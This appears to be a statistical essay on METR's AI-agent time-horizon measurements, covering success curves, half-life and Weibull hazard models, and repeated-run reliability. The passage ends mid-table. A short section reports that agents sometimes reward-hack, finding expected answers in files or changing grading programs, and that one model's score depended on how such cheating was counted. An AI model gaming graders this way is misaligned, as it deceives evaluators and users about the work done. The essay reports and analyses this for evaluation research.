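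Another reason not to rely on the 80% figures is that the fitted curve has only two parameters, so its upper part can't move independently of its lower part. In a note on limitations that METR published in January 2026, Thomas Kwa explains that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model got better at its hardest tasks. New successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve, including the part over short tasks, where the model's performance hasn't changed. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but thought that METR had too few tasks to fit one with many more parameters.

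The problem gets worse at higher success rates. Extended to 99%, the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of about 38 seconds, and the early curve for Opus 4.6 gives about 9 seconds. Taken literally, these figures would make the newer model less dependable on half-minute tasks. It is more likely that results on tasks of many hours set the slope of the curve, which should not be extended as far as 99%.

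Kwa estimated for METR that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A model that fails 1% of tasks has a 60% chance of passing 50 out of 50, so a 50-task test would usually show no failures. With 300 tasks, the chance of passing them all falls to 5%. The tasks would also need to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

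METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been so alike. This is a reasonable guess, but the widening gap between the two horizons for Opus 4.6 is some evidence against it, and there is very little data on 99% reliability.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Of the 228 tasks in the revised suite, 31 take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26. These long tasks determine the horizons of the strongest models.

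*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, made a similar criticism of the original tasks. Only 14 of them took people between one and four hours, the range the best models had reached in 2025, and the subject of each was public. A developer who trained a model on similar cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises could raise its horizon, perhaps unintentionally, without making it better at long tasks in general. Kwa partly accepts this in his note, writing that the suite's size was fine at first but was becoming a problem because it had too few tasks longer than two hours. He adds that developers can turn anything a computer can grade into a training exercise, which makes it hard to build an automatically graded test that doesn't overstate models' abilities.

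The human times also contain errors. METR leaves out failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But this makes tasks look shorter than they are, since someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. In the original study, only about half of the attempts on the longer tasks succeeded (286 of 558).

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

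An error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the doubling time, because it multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, shifting the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length could change the slope. ErnestScribbler mentions a possible error of this kind that he could not test for. If METR gave the harder tasks to its better testers, those tasks would look shorter than they should. Kwa reports a similar worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham, that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of the long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

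### Runs in which the agent cheats

Agents sometimes pass a task without doing it, for example by finding the expected answer in a file or changing the program that grades the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches for it with language models, with keywords and by hand, and several people review each suspicious run before METR decides its score.

When there are few long tasks, the rule for scoring runs in which the model cheats can decide the result. Suppose a model honestly passes 10 of the 31 longest tasks, cheats on another 10 and fails the remaining 11. Its success rate on them is 32% if cheating counts as failure, 48% if METR leaves those tasks out, and 65% if cheating counts as success. The 50% horizon is below the length of these tasks under the first rule and above it under the third. Counting cheating as failure makes sense because a user who wants the work done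 gets nothing from a cheat. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there, which is a reason to use one of the other rules.

In June 2026, METR's time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored the model's cheating, and METR said the figures were not robust.

### Other kinds of work

These numbers come mostly from software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. When METR applied the method to other domains, it found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen, partly because models were poor at visual perception. If the horizon is 40 times shorter, a model that completes four-hour programming tasks half the time would complete six-minute screen tasks half the time. Horizons grew exponentially in the other domains too. However,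 human time does not always predict success. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a decent guide to working hours, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

Even within software, a task's measured length depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues had contractors do some of METR's own programming jobs, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire could do in two hours, though someone who already knows the project might need twenty minutes.

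Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the measurements support almost none of what people conclude from them. He considers the tasks contrived and says the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR concedes much of the first charge, and its paper lists how the tasks differ from real work: a computer can score every task, no other agents interfere, and few tasks punish a single mistake. This last difference matters for compounding errors because an agent that can always try again faces an easier test than one that can't.

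METR's main answer is that the trend matters more than any single horizon. METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether conditions change during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. If every horizon were ten times too long, models would reach a given length 3.3 doublings later, which is under two years at 212 days per doubling. This answer is strong against errors that stay the same from year to year. It is weaker if training improves models mainly at work a computer can grade, because the gap between test and workplace performance would then grow.

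In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam claims that this has happened, relying largely on figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

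Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two figures for each month, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a rough 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far below the 12 hours or more that METR measured for the best models in the first half of the year, but the growth amounts to a doubling every five months, which is not slow. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This agrees with Naam's observation that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than forecasts built on METR's chart, but each curve is based on only two points, and 16 minutes lies well outside the range they cover.

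Some of the difference in level may again come from whose working time is measured. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the code, two hours for them could be ten or more for METR's contractors, and most of the gap would disappear. The slow growth at 80% would remain, and would mean that agents are finishing more of the long tasks while still failing many of the short ones, which a single 50% horizon can't show.

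## Constant and falling failure rates: the half-life model and its revision

Estimating an agent's success rate on tasks much shorter or longer than its 50% horizon requires knowing the shape of its success curve. METR's log-logistic curve is convenient and fits its data reasonably well, but METR did not derive it from an account of how agents fail. In May 2025, Ord derived a curve from such an account. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need.

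### An agent's half-life

Let λ (lambda) be the hazard rate per minute of human time. Cut a task that takes a person t minutes into n equal pieces, so short that the chance of failing in each is very close to λt/n. The agent completes the task if it gets through all n pieces, which has probability (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches

S(t) = e^(−λt)

where S(t) is the chance of success and e is about 2.718. It is the formula pⁿ again, with minutes of human time in place of steps.

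Success is 50% when λt equals ln(2), or 0.693, so T50 = 0.693 / λ. An agent with a hazard of 1% per minute has a T50 of about 69 minutes. It completes half of all 69-minute tasks, a quarter of tasks twice as long and an eighth of tasks three times as long. T50 is therefore a half-life, like that of a radioactive sample, but measured in human working time.

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, since e^(−2λt) is the square of e^(−λt). A 90% success rate would fall to 81% on a task twice as long, and a 10% success rate would fall to 1%. In Ord's two-day puzzle, a 50% chance of succeeding at Monday's work becomes a 25% chance of succeeding at both days' work for the same reason.

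The model allows steps of any size. An hour-long task carries the same risk whether it is treated as a single block, as six ten-minute blocks, or as one 20-minute block and forty one-minute blocks. But the model does assume that the agent must complete every part and can't make up for a part that went wrong. Ord therefore took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many sub-tasks in sequence, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

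A constant hazard also means that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already worked without failing. An agent that has got through three hours of a four-hour task has the same chance of finishing as an agent starting a one-hour task. This is surprising for an agent that reasons, as Ord noted, because by the fourth hour it should know the code, the tools and the aim much better than at the start.

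Under a constant failure rate, the horizon at any success rate p is T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is about a third of T50, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth, so an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would have horizons of 19 minutes, 9 minutes and 52 seconds at those rates. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. With horizons doubling every seven months, Ord estimated that the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after it.

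### Testing the one-third prediction

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, about a third as long. METR's estimate of the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the estimates were. He also drew exponential curves over METR's plots for six agents. Overall they fitted about as well as METR's curves, though better for some agents and worse for others. Since an exponential curve has one adjustable number and METR's has two, he thought the simpler curve should be the default until someone showed otherwise. He did not claim that the hazard was exactly constant, and he noted that nobody had yet done a formal statistical comparison.

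If the hazard were constant, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. Newer models fit this prediction less well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes both horizons from METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |
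| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |

All six ratios are too high, though each is uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 80% horizon alone runs from 27 to 170 minutes.

Errors in the human times explain part of the excess, because they mix tasks that an agent can do with tasks that it can't, which flattens its curve. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. It added more random error to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. For Opus 4.6 this gave a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes. METR warns against relying on these numbers, because the extrapolation is very uncertain. But even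 with the correction, the ratio of the two horizons is 6, about twice what a constant hazard implies.

Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 50% horizon fell because the curve became steeper without the failures on short tasks.

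I think those slips are direct evidence against the half-life model, not just a nuisance that could explain the high ratio. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours should fail a one-minute task about once in a thousand attempts, and a ten-minute task about once in a hundred. If it fails short tasks more often than this, its hazard per minute is higher on short tasks than on long ones.

### Hamilton's reanalysis

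In 2025, Ord had noticed that the results for people departed from the model. METR's human testers succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks (Ord gives 6%, but that is the figure for six-hour tasks), yet their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting sub-tasks that have gone wrong. Another possible explanation he gave is that the human curve pools people of different ability. The most able people account for most of the successes on long tasks, so the pooled curve would fall more slowly than an exponential even if each person's hazard were constant.

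In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, the next simplest in survival analysis:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s is the task length at which the success rate has fallen to 37%. The hazard at length t is proportional to t^(k−1), so the shape k determines how the hazard changes as tasks get longer. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. If k is 0.6, the hazard at 100 minutes is 40% of the hazard at 10 minutes. Many types of machine have a k below 1 early in their lives, because the ones with manufacturing defects break down in the first weeks and the rest keep working.

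Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, and about 0.37 for humans. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's range for leading models as 0.6 to 0.9, whereas Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes the values as clustered around 0.6. This difference has a nontrivial effect on predicted success on other tasks, as shown below for an agent that succeeds half the time on a one-hour task.

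| Shape k | 6-minute task | 2-hour task | 10-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 27% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 35% | 6% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 74% | 41% | 20% |

An agent with a Weibull shape parameter k of 0.9 is nearly indistinguishable from one with a constant failure rate, except on tasks that it almost always fails. An agent with k at 0.6 succeeds much more often on long tasks than Ord's first model predicts, and less often on short ones. The human value of k, 0.37, explains the result that had struck Ord. A Weibull curve with that k and a 50% success rate at an hour and a half gives a 22% success rate at 12 hours.

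Ord gave up the constant hazard because the estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model. If the true value were 1, they should have scattered on both sides of it. A better fit alone would not have been decisive. In his post of 4 February 2026, he notes that a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as one without it.

This reasoning is sound but limited, because it concerns the curve for a whole collection of tasks. Zhao shows that a collection that mixes easier and harder tasks can produce k below 1 even if the hazard within each task is constant, a possibility Ord had raised in his original paper. The reason k is below 1 doesn't matter for predicting an agent's success rate on a new task of a given length from the same sort of collection, and the rest of this section uses the curves only for that.

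Given two agents with the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower k completes more of the very long tasks and fewer of the very short ones. Ord does not conclude whether a low k is good or bad in general. The lower-k agent might suit someone who can check the results and discard the failures, but it would not suit someone who needs many small jobs done without supervision.

### What has improved from one model to the next

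Hamilton found no clear link between k and how capable a model is. Newer models had much larger values of s, but k had hardly changed over the years. If k stays fixed, every horizon is a fixed multiple of s, so the horizons at 50%, 80% and 99% all grow at the same rate.

METR's 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same rate, and Ord argued in 2025 that equal doubling times at every success rate mean that the hazard is shrinking by the same factor throughout the task. If every horizon doubles, the new agent does as well on a task of any length as the old one did on a task half as long, so the whole success curve stretches to twice its length. An improvement that only removed failures late in long tasks could not do this, because it would leave the short horizons at high success rates unchanged. If the hazard is a constant λ, stretching the curve this way is the same as halving λ,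 so horizons that double every seven months mean that λ halves every seven months.

Ord states the argument for a curve of any shape, but that version needs a correction. When the curve stretches to twice its length, the new agent's hazard at minute 60 is half the old agent's hazard at minute 30. If the hazard falls as tasks get longer, the old agent's hazard was higher at minute 30 than at minute 60, so the hazard at minute 60 falls by less than half. With a Weibull curve and k at 0.6, reducing the hazard at every length by 34% doubles all the horizons, and halving the hazard makes the horizons 3.2 times as long.

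In the Weibull case, the hazard still falls by the same proportion at every minute, but this isn't true of METR's log-logistic curve. With β at 1, that curve's hazard at minute t is 1 / (T50 + t). If T50 doubles from 60 minutes to 120, the horizons at all other success rates double too, but the hazard falls by nearly half in the first minute and by only 8% ten hours in. Equal doubling times therefore imply a uniformly shrinking hazard if the curve is exponential or Weibull, but not if it is log-logistic. The evidence for equal doubling times comes from only two success rates.

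The result for Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord. He had seen Hamilton's preliminary results before METR released its data on this model, and he was quite sure that its k would be closer to the human value, because a lower k would explain exactly why its 50% horizon was so long while its 80% horizon was only average. The fit instead gave it a k like that of other agents and an s like that of humans. Ord could only suggest that the data for any one model are few and noisy.

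After METR's correction of March 2026, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons of Opus 4.5 is still large by the standard of the half-life model, but about normal for an agent with a k of 0.6. That k implies a 50% horizon 6.6 times the 80% horizon, and the ratio for Opus 4.5 in Metavert's table is 6.0. With the human k, the ratio would be 21, and the 80% horizon would be 14 minutes instead of 49. Opus 4.6 has the most human-like ratio in the table, which would need a k of about 0.49, but much of the ratio's size comes from noise in the human times and from the model's slips on short tasks.

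### Two curves that agree in the middle

The Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve each have two adjustable numbers, and they fit the data almost equally well. In Hamilton's comparison, the log-logistic fitted slightly better. In its March note, METR ran a stricter test. It left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each kind of curve to the remaining results, and checked how well the curve predicted results for the omitted family. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's own. A log-logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests that the differences in slope between models are mostly noise.

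The two curves also give similar horizons. After METR's correction for errors in the human times, Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes on the logistic curve and 1 hour 14 minutes on the Weibull curve. Its 50% horizon is 7 hours 38 minutes on the logistic curve and 6 hours 49 minutes on the Weibull curve.

The Weibull and log-logistic curves no longer agree at a 99% success rate. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic, while Hamilton mentions factors of ten and a hundred for very high success rates. No single ratio is right because the ratio depends on how steep the curves are and where they meet.

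An agent whose log-logistic curve has a T50 of one hour and a β of 1 succeeds 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks and 20% of the time on four-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon is 36 seconds. A Weibull curve with the same T50 can match that curve at one more point. Matching it at the 80% horizon requires a k of 0.82, while matching it at the 20% horizon requires a k of 0.61.

| | Log-logistic, β = 1 | Weibull, k = 0.82 | Weibull, k = 0.61 |
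|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 36-second task | 99% | 98.4% | 95.8% |
| Success on a 15-minute task | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| Success on a 1-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 4-hour task | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| Success on a 24-hour task | 4% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 99% horizon | 36 seconds | 20 seconds | 3.4 seconds |

The Weibull curve shortens the 99% horizon by a factor of 1.8 if it matches the log-logistic curve on short tasks, and by a factor of 11 if it matches on long ones. For an agent with a flatter log-logistic curve (β = 0.8), matching at 20% gives a factor of 19, close to Ord's figure of one twentieth.

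Probably neither curve holds that far out. If the human curve, with k at 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, were a Weibull curve even for very short tasks, people would have a 99% horizon of about 0.06 seconds. That is less time than it takes to read a word, so the formula can't describe how often people fail at such tasks. The log-logistic curve tends to err in the other direction. METR notes that it predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, whereas real agents sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial. Research on human reliability suggests that people get trivial tasks wrong once in every 100 to 200 attempts, and with this in mind METR tried capping the predicted success rate at 99.5%. An agent that fails more than one trivial task in 100 has no 99% horizon.

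Ord slightly favours the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but his main conclusion is that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. The 80% estimates are also uncertain. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted the same results with a model in which tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. For a randomly chosen task, he got an 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's 15. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own, similar model had given recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He thought the two statistical models differed mainly in how they handled tasks whose human completion times are only estimates.

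The revision implies a longer wait for dependable agents. Under the half-life model, the 99% horizon is 6.1 doublings behind the 50% horizon. Under a Weibull curve with k at 0.6, it is 10.2 doublings behind. At the seven-month doubling time that Ord used, the time for the 99% horizon to reach today's 50% horizon grows from under four years to about six.

### How sharp the rise is on a task of fixed length

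The choice of curve also determines how suddenly an agent is predicted to go from usually failing a kind of task to usually completing it. One way to measure this is to count how many times the agent's 50% horizon must double for its success rate on tasks of one length, say eight hours, to rise from 10% to 75%.

To raise an agent's success rate on a task from 10% to 75% under a constant hazard, its half-life has to grow by a factor of 8, or three doublings, because the agent completes 10% of tasks that are 3.32 half-lives long and 75% of tasks that are 0.415 half-lives long. On a Weibull curve with k below 1, each doubling of the horizon raises success less, so the same improvement takes 3/k doublings, or 5 if k is 0.6. On a log-logistic curve, the odds of success have to rise from 1/9 to 3, a factor of 27. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds by 2^β, so this takes 4.75/β doublings,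 or about 8 if β is 0.6.

Converting doublings into months requires a doubling time. Metavert gives 129 days for METR's current fit to models since 2023, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158 days. Moss's reanalysis gives a similar figure, about 4.3 months. The table also includes METR's pre-correction figure of 89 days for models since 2024, and the figure of 196 days for the full series since 2019.

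| Success curve | Doublings from 10% to 75% | Months at 89 days | Months at 129 days | Months at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.0 | 9 | 13 | 19 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 5.0 | 15 | 21 | 32 |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.84 | 5.7 | 17 | 24 | 37 |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.6 | 7.9 | 23 | 34 | 51 |

At the current rate of improvement, an agent that completes 10% of eight-hour tasks would complete 75% of them after about a year if its hazard is constant during a task, and after nearly three years on the flattest curve.

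The flattest curve is probably too flat for a typical model. Its β of 0.6 is the value for Opus 4.6, the lowest among the ten leading models that Zhao fitted on METR's revised tasks. The highest is 1.01, for Gemini 3 Pro. Across the ten models, the rise from 10% to 75% success takes between 4.7 and 7.8 doublings. The shared slope that predicted best in METR's test is a more sensible choice for a forecast, since Fithian also found that it beat separate slopes on all but one of 12 measures of accuracy. METR's note doesn't include the slope, but its noise-corrected horizons for Opus 4.6 on that curve are 7 hours 51 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 30 minutes at 80%, which correspond to a β of about 0.84.

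With that slope, the rise takes 5.7 doublings on the log-logistic curve and 5 on the Weibull curve with k at 0.6. The two families are again close in the middle, and the choice between them matters less than how flat the curve is. Hamilton's k is disputed, and if leading agents have a k of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the rise takes 3.3 doublings instead of 5, or 14 months at the current rate instead of 21.

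The families of curves differ again at low success rates, which matters for anyone who wants early warning of a new ability. With a constant hazard, an agent goes from 1% to 10% on a fixed task in one doubling of its time horizon, or about four months at the current rate. The same rise takes seven months on the Weibull curve with k at 0.6, and a year and a half on the log-logistic curve with β at 0.84. If the hazard is constant, a laboratory that tests a model on a dangerous task twice a year, with a few dozen runs per test, could see no successes in one test and several in the next. On the log-logistic curve, it would probably see an occasional success in two or three tests before the rate reached 10%.

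On every curve, an agent's success rate takes longer to rise from 75% to 99% than from 10% to 75%. The later rise takes 4.8 doublings with a constant hazard, 6 on the log-logistic curve with β at 0.84, and 8.1 on the Weibull curve. At the current rate, that is between 20 and 34 months.

All of these waits assume that the curve keeps its shape as the horizon grows, and that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. The second assumption fails between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises. Models crossed most of that range during the years used to estimate the 129-day figure, so for tasks of several hours, the same number of doublings may take longer than the table shows.

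## Why a success curve cannot show how failure develops within a task

Hamilton's fits imply a hazard rate that falls as tasks get longer. This could be because an agent's risk of failing declines as it works through a task, as Ord inferred, or because the tasks differ in other ways. The fits can't establish which, because METR's agents never attempted the same task at two different lengths.

### A falling average built from constant hazards

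Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks at every length. Its half-life is four hours on the easy tasks and 15 minutes on the hard ones. Within any single task, its hazard is constant.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Hazard of the average curve, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% | 1.8% |
| 30 minutes | 92% | 25% | 58% | 1.2% |
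| 1 hour | 84% | 6% | 45% | 0.6% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 0.3% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0.002% | 25% | 0.3% |

The hazard of the average curve falls by a factor of six between 15 minutes and four hours, although no task has a falling hazard. At 15 minutes, about a third of the agent's successes are on hard tasks, and it loses many of these successes as the tasks get longer. At two hours, nearly all of its successes are on easy tasks, so the average hazard is close to the low hazard of those tasks. A Weibull curve through the first and last averages has a shape parameter of about 0.53, which an analyst could easily mistake for a sign that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task.

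Zhao traces this effect to a 1979 demography paper by Vaupel, Manton and Stallard, *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, which gave each person a multiplier, called frailty, on their risk of dying. Frail people tend to die first, so the survivors are increasingly robust, and the population's death rate rises more slowly with age than any one person's risk.

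### What a fitted curve can rule out

In his November 2026 preprint, Ruiqi Zhao works out how much a success curve can reveal about the hazard within tasks. He gives every task its own frailty, Z, and writes the agent's chance of success on it as

p = e^(−Z × (t/s)^k)

A task with twice the Z has twice the hazard at every minute. The shape k now describes a single task, and if k is above 1, the hazard rises during that task. Hamilton's shape describes the average over many tasks. The two shapes are equal only if all tasks of the same length are equally hard.

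Differences in Z can only flatten the average curve. Zhao proves that tasks can produce a log-logistic curve with slope β if and only if their k is at least β. If β is 0.8, the hazard within tasks could be falling slightly (k between 0.8 and 1), constant, or rising at any rate. If β is exactly 1, it could be constant or rising. The curve determines the direction only when β is above 1, because the hazard must then rise. The same rule holds for a Weibull curve, so Hamilton's 0.6 is a lower limit on k within tasks.

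Tasks with constant hazards have exponential success curves, but the average of those curves can be log-logistic if the hazards vary enough between tasks. Suppose the hazards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/T50. The average success rate at length t is then exactly 1 / (1 + t/T50), which is METR's formula with β = 1. For an agent with a T50 of one hour, this means that a tenth of tasks have half-lives under 18 minutes and another tenth have half-lives over six and a half hours.

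Zhao also simulated data with a constant hazard within each task and a different spread of difficulty. A Weibull curve fitted to the results had a shape parameter of 0.532. An analyst who took that figure at face value would conclude that the hazard falls by more than a quarter with each doubling of length.

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon gives a quick check of whether a published curve is informative about how the hazard changes within a task. On a log-logistic curve, β is at or below 1 whenever this ratio is at least four, as it is for all six recent models in Metavert's figures. More tasks would make those curves more precise, but if β stayed below 1, they would still be compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises.

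### Running each task twice

METR's agents attempted most tasks several times, but the success curve doesn't show how often attempts at the same task had the same result. In the example above, an agent succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks. If it tries each of them twice, it succeeds both times on 71% of the easy ones and 0.4% of the hard ones, an average of 36%. Its success rate for single attempts at two-hour tasks is also 36%.

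The match follows from Zhao's formula. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is p², and squaring p doubles the exponent in the formula. Multiplying the task length by 2^(1/k) also doubles the exponent, because that factor raised to the power k is 2. This holds for every task, whatever its Z, so it also holds for the average across tasks. The curve for "two runs both succeed" is therefore the single-run curve shifted by 1/k doublings of task length. With a constant hazard, k is 1 and the shift is one doubling, as in the example.

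An agent with a T50 of one hour and a β of 0.8 has the same single-run curve for every k in the table below, but the results of running each one-hour task twice vary with k.

| k within tasks | Shift, in doublings | Task length with the same success rate in one run | Both runs succeed on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (falling hazard) | 1.25 | 2 hours 23 minutes | 33% |
| 1 (constant) | 1 | 2 hours | 36% |
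| 2 (rising) | 0.5 | 1 hour 25 minutes | 43% |
| 4 (rising steeply) | 0.25 | 1 hour 11 minutes | 47% |

If the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others, the two runs would both succeed 50% of the time and the shift would be zero. High agreement between runs means that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. These differences flatten the average curve. For the average to fall as steeply as METR's curve does, the chance of success on each individual task must fall even more steeply, which requires a high k.

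Tran-Truong and Le had already suggested a simpler use of repeated runs in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026). They compare how often several runs all succeed with the single-run success rate raised to the power of the number of runs. They treat a large gap as a warning that the runs share some hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task. In the one-hour example, two runs both succeed 36% of the time, while squaring the single-run rate of 45% gives only 20%. This comparison detects the mixture but doesn't show how the hazard develops within a task.

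In METR's data, repeated runs by one AI on one task usually all succeed or all fail. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen found that this happened in 83% of such sets of runs. The share would be about 60% if METR's curve gave the right success rate for every task and the runs were independent. Agents can look less consistent on other tests. For every model it covers, a reliability tracker at Princeton reports a substantial gap between the tasks an agent solves at least once in several attempts and those it solves every time.

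### What METR's repeated runs suggest

METR publishes the raw data for both its original tasks and the revised suite of January 2026. For each model, Zhao fitted a logistic curve to the single-run results and a second curve with the same slope to the rate at which pairs of runs both succeeded. The horizontal distance between the curves is his estimate of 1/k, and an estimate below 1 points to a rising hazard.

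In his fit to the first release, GPT-5 has a single-run horizon of 121 minutes, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks of that length. Requiring two runs to both succeed shortens the horizon by 0.27 doublings, to about 100 minutes. If GPT-5's hazard were constant within tasks, the two-run horizon would be 60 minutes.

The first release includes five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes: o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The estimates of 1/k for these models range from 0.24 to 0.45, and all five 95% intervals lie below 1. When Zhao uses only pairs of runs that METR started in different batches, all five intervals end at or below 0.79. Given his assumptions, this is evidence against a constant or falling hazard. The result doesn't depend on the Weibull formula, because Zhao proves that the shift is at least one doubling whenever the average hazard since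 the start of a task never rises.

The results from the second release are less clear. When Zhao uses all tasks, nine of the ten leading models have intervals below 1. None of the ten do on the tasks METR timed with people, and neither do any of the six models he could test on tasks with estimated times. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also rose. Across all eligible models, the median 1/k is 0.66 on all tasks, 0.78 on timed tasks and 0.98 on tasks with estimated times, though the set of models differs slightly each time. Mixing the two kinds of task may have produced part of the apparent rise in the hazard, but Zhao could not identify the cause.

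The two releases are also not independent tests, since they share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs. Their estimates can still differ for the same model. GPT-5's β is 1.11 in the first release, which would be enough to infer a rising hazard without repeated runs, but 0.79 in the second, which does not show whether the hazard rises or falls.

If the data clearly showed that the hazard falls within tasks, the interval for 1/k would lie wholly above 1. None of the analyses that Zhao counts as evidence gives such an interval. Some of the intervals are wide, so a falling hazard is still possible, but the repeated runs don't support Ord's revised conclusion.

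Another analysis of the same runs gives a similar figure. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría (2026) calculated the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding, and found that, averaged over models, it was 2.33 times shorter than the single-run horizon in the first release and 2.39 times shorter in the second. If the hazard were constant within tasks, it would be four times shorter. In Zhao's model, the ratios correspond to a k of about 1.6. Merlet Echavarría used the ratios to measure how far reliability lags behind ability, not to study the hazard.

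### What the inference assumes

Interpreting k as a change in the hazard during a task depends most on the assumption that a long task starts out like a short one. For example, the first hour of a four-hour task must carry the same risk as a one-hour task of the same frailty. METR's data can't test this assumption because no task appears at two lengths.

Without that assumption, a k above 1 means only that the risk of failure grows faster than the time a task takes a human. This could happen because errors make later errors more likely, or because longer tasks tend to need harder ideas.

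Zhao also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, that the average curve is log-logistic, and that runs of the same task are independent. He examines five ways such conditions could fail and calculates an example of each.

| Source of bias | Effect on the estimated shift (1/k) in Zhao's examples |
|---|---|
| Runs of the same task are correlated | 0.5 becomes 0.37 with a correlation of 0.1, and 0.63 with −0.1 |
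| The number of runs depends on a task's difficulty | 1 becomes 1.14 or 1.73 |
| The mix of task types changes with length | 0.5 becomes 0.70 or 0.32 |
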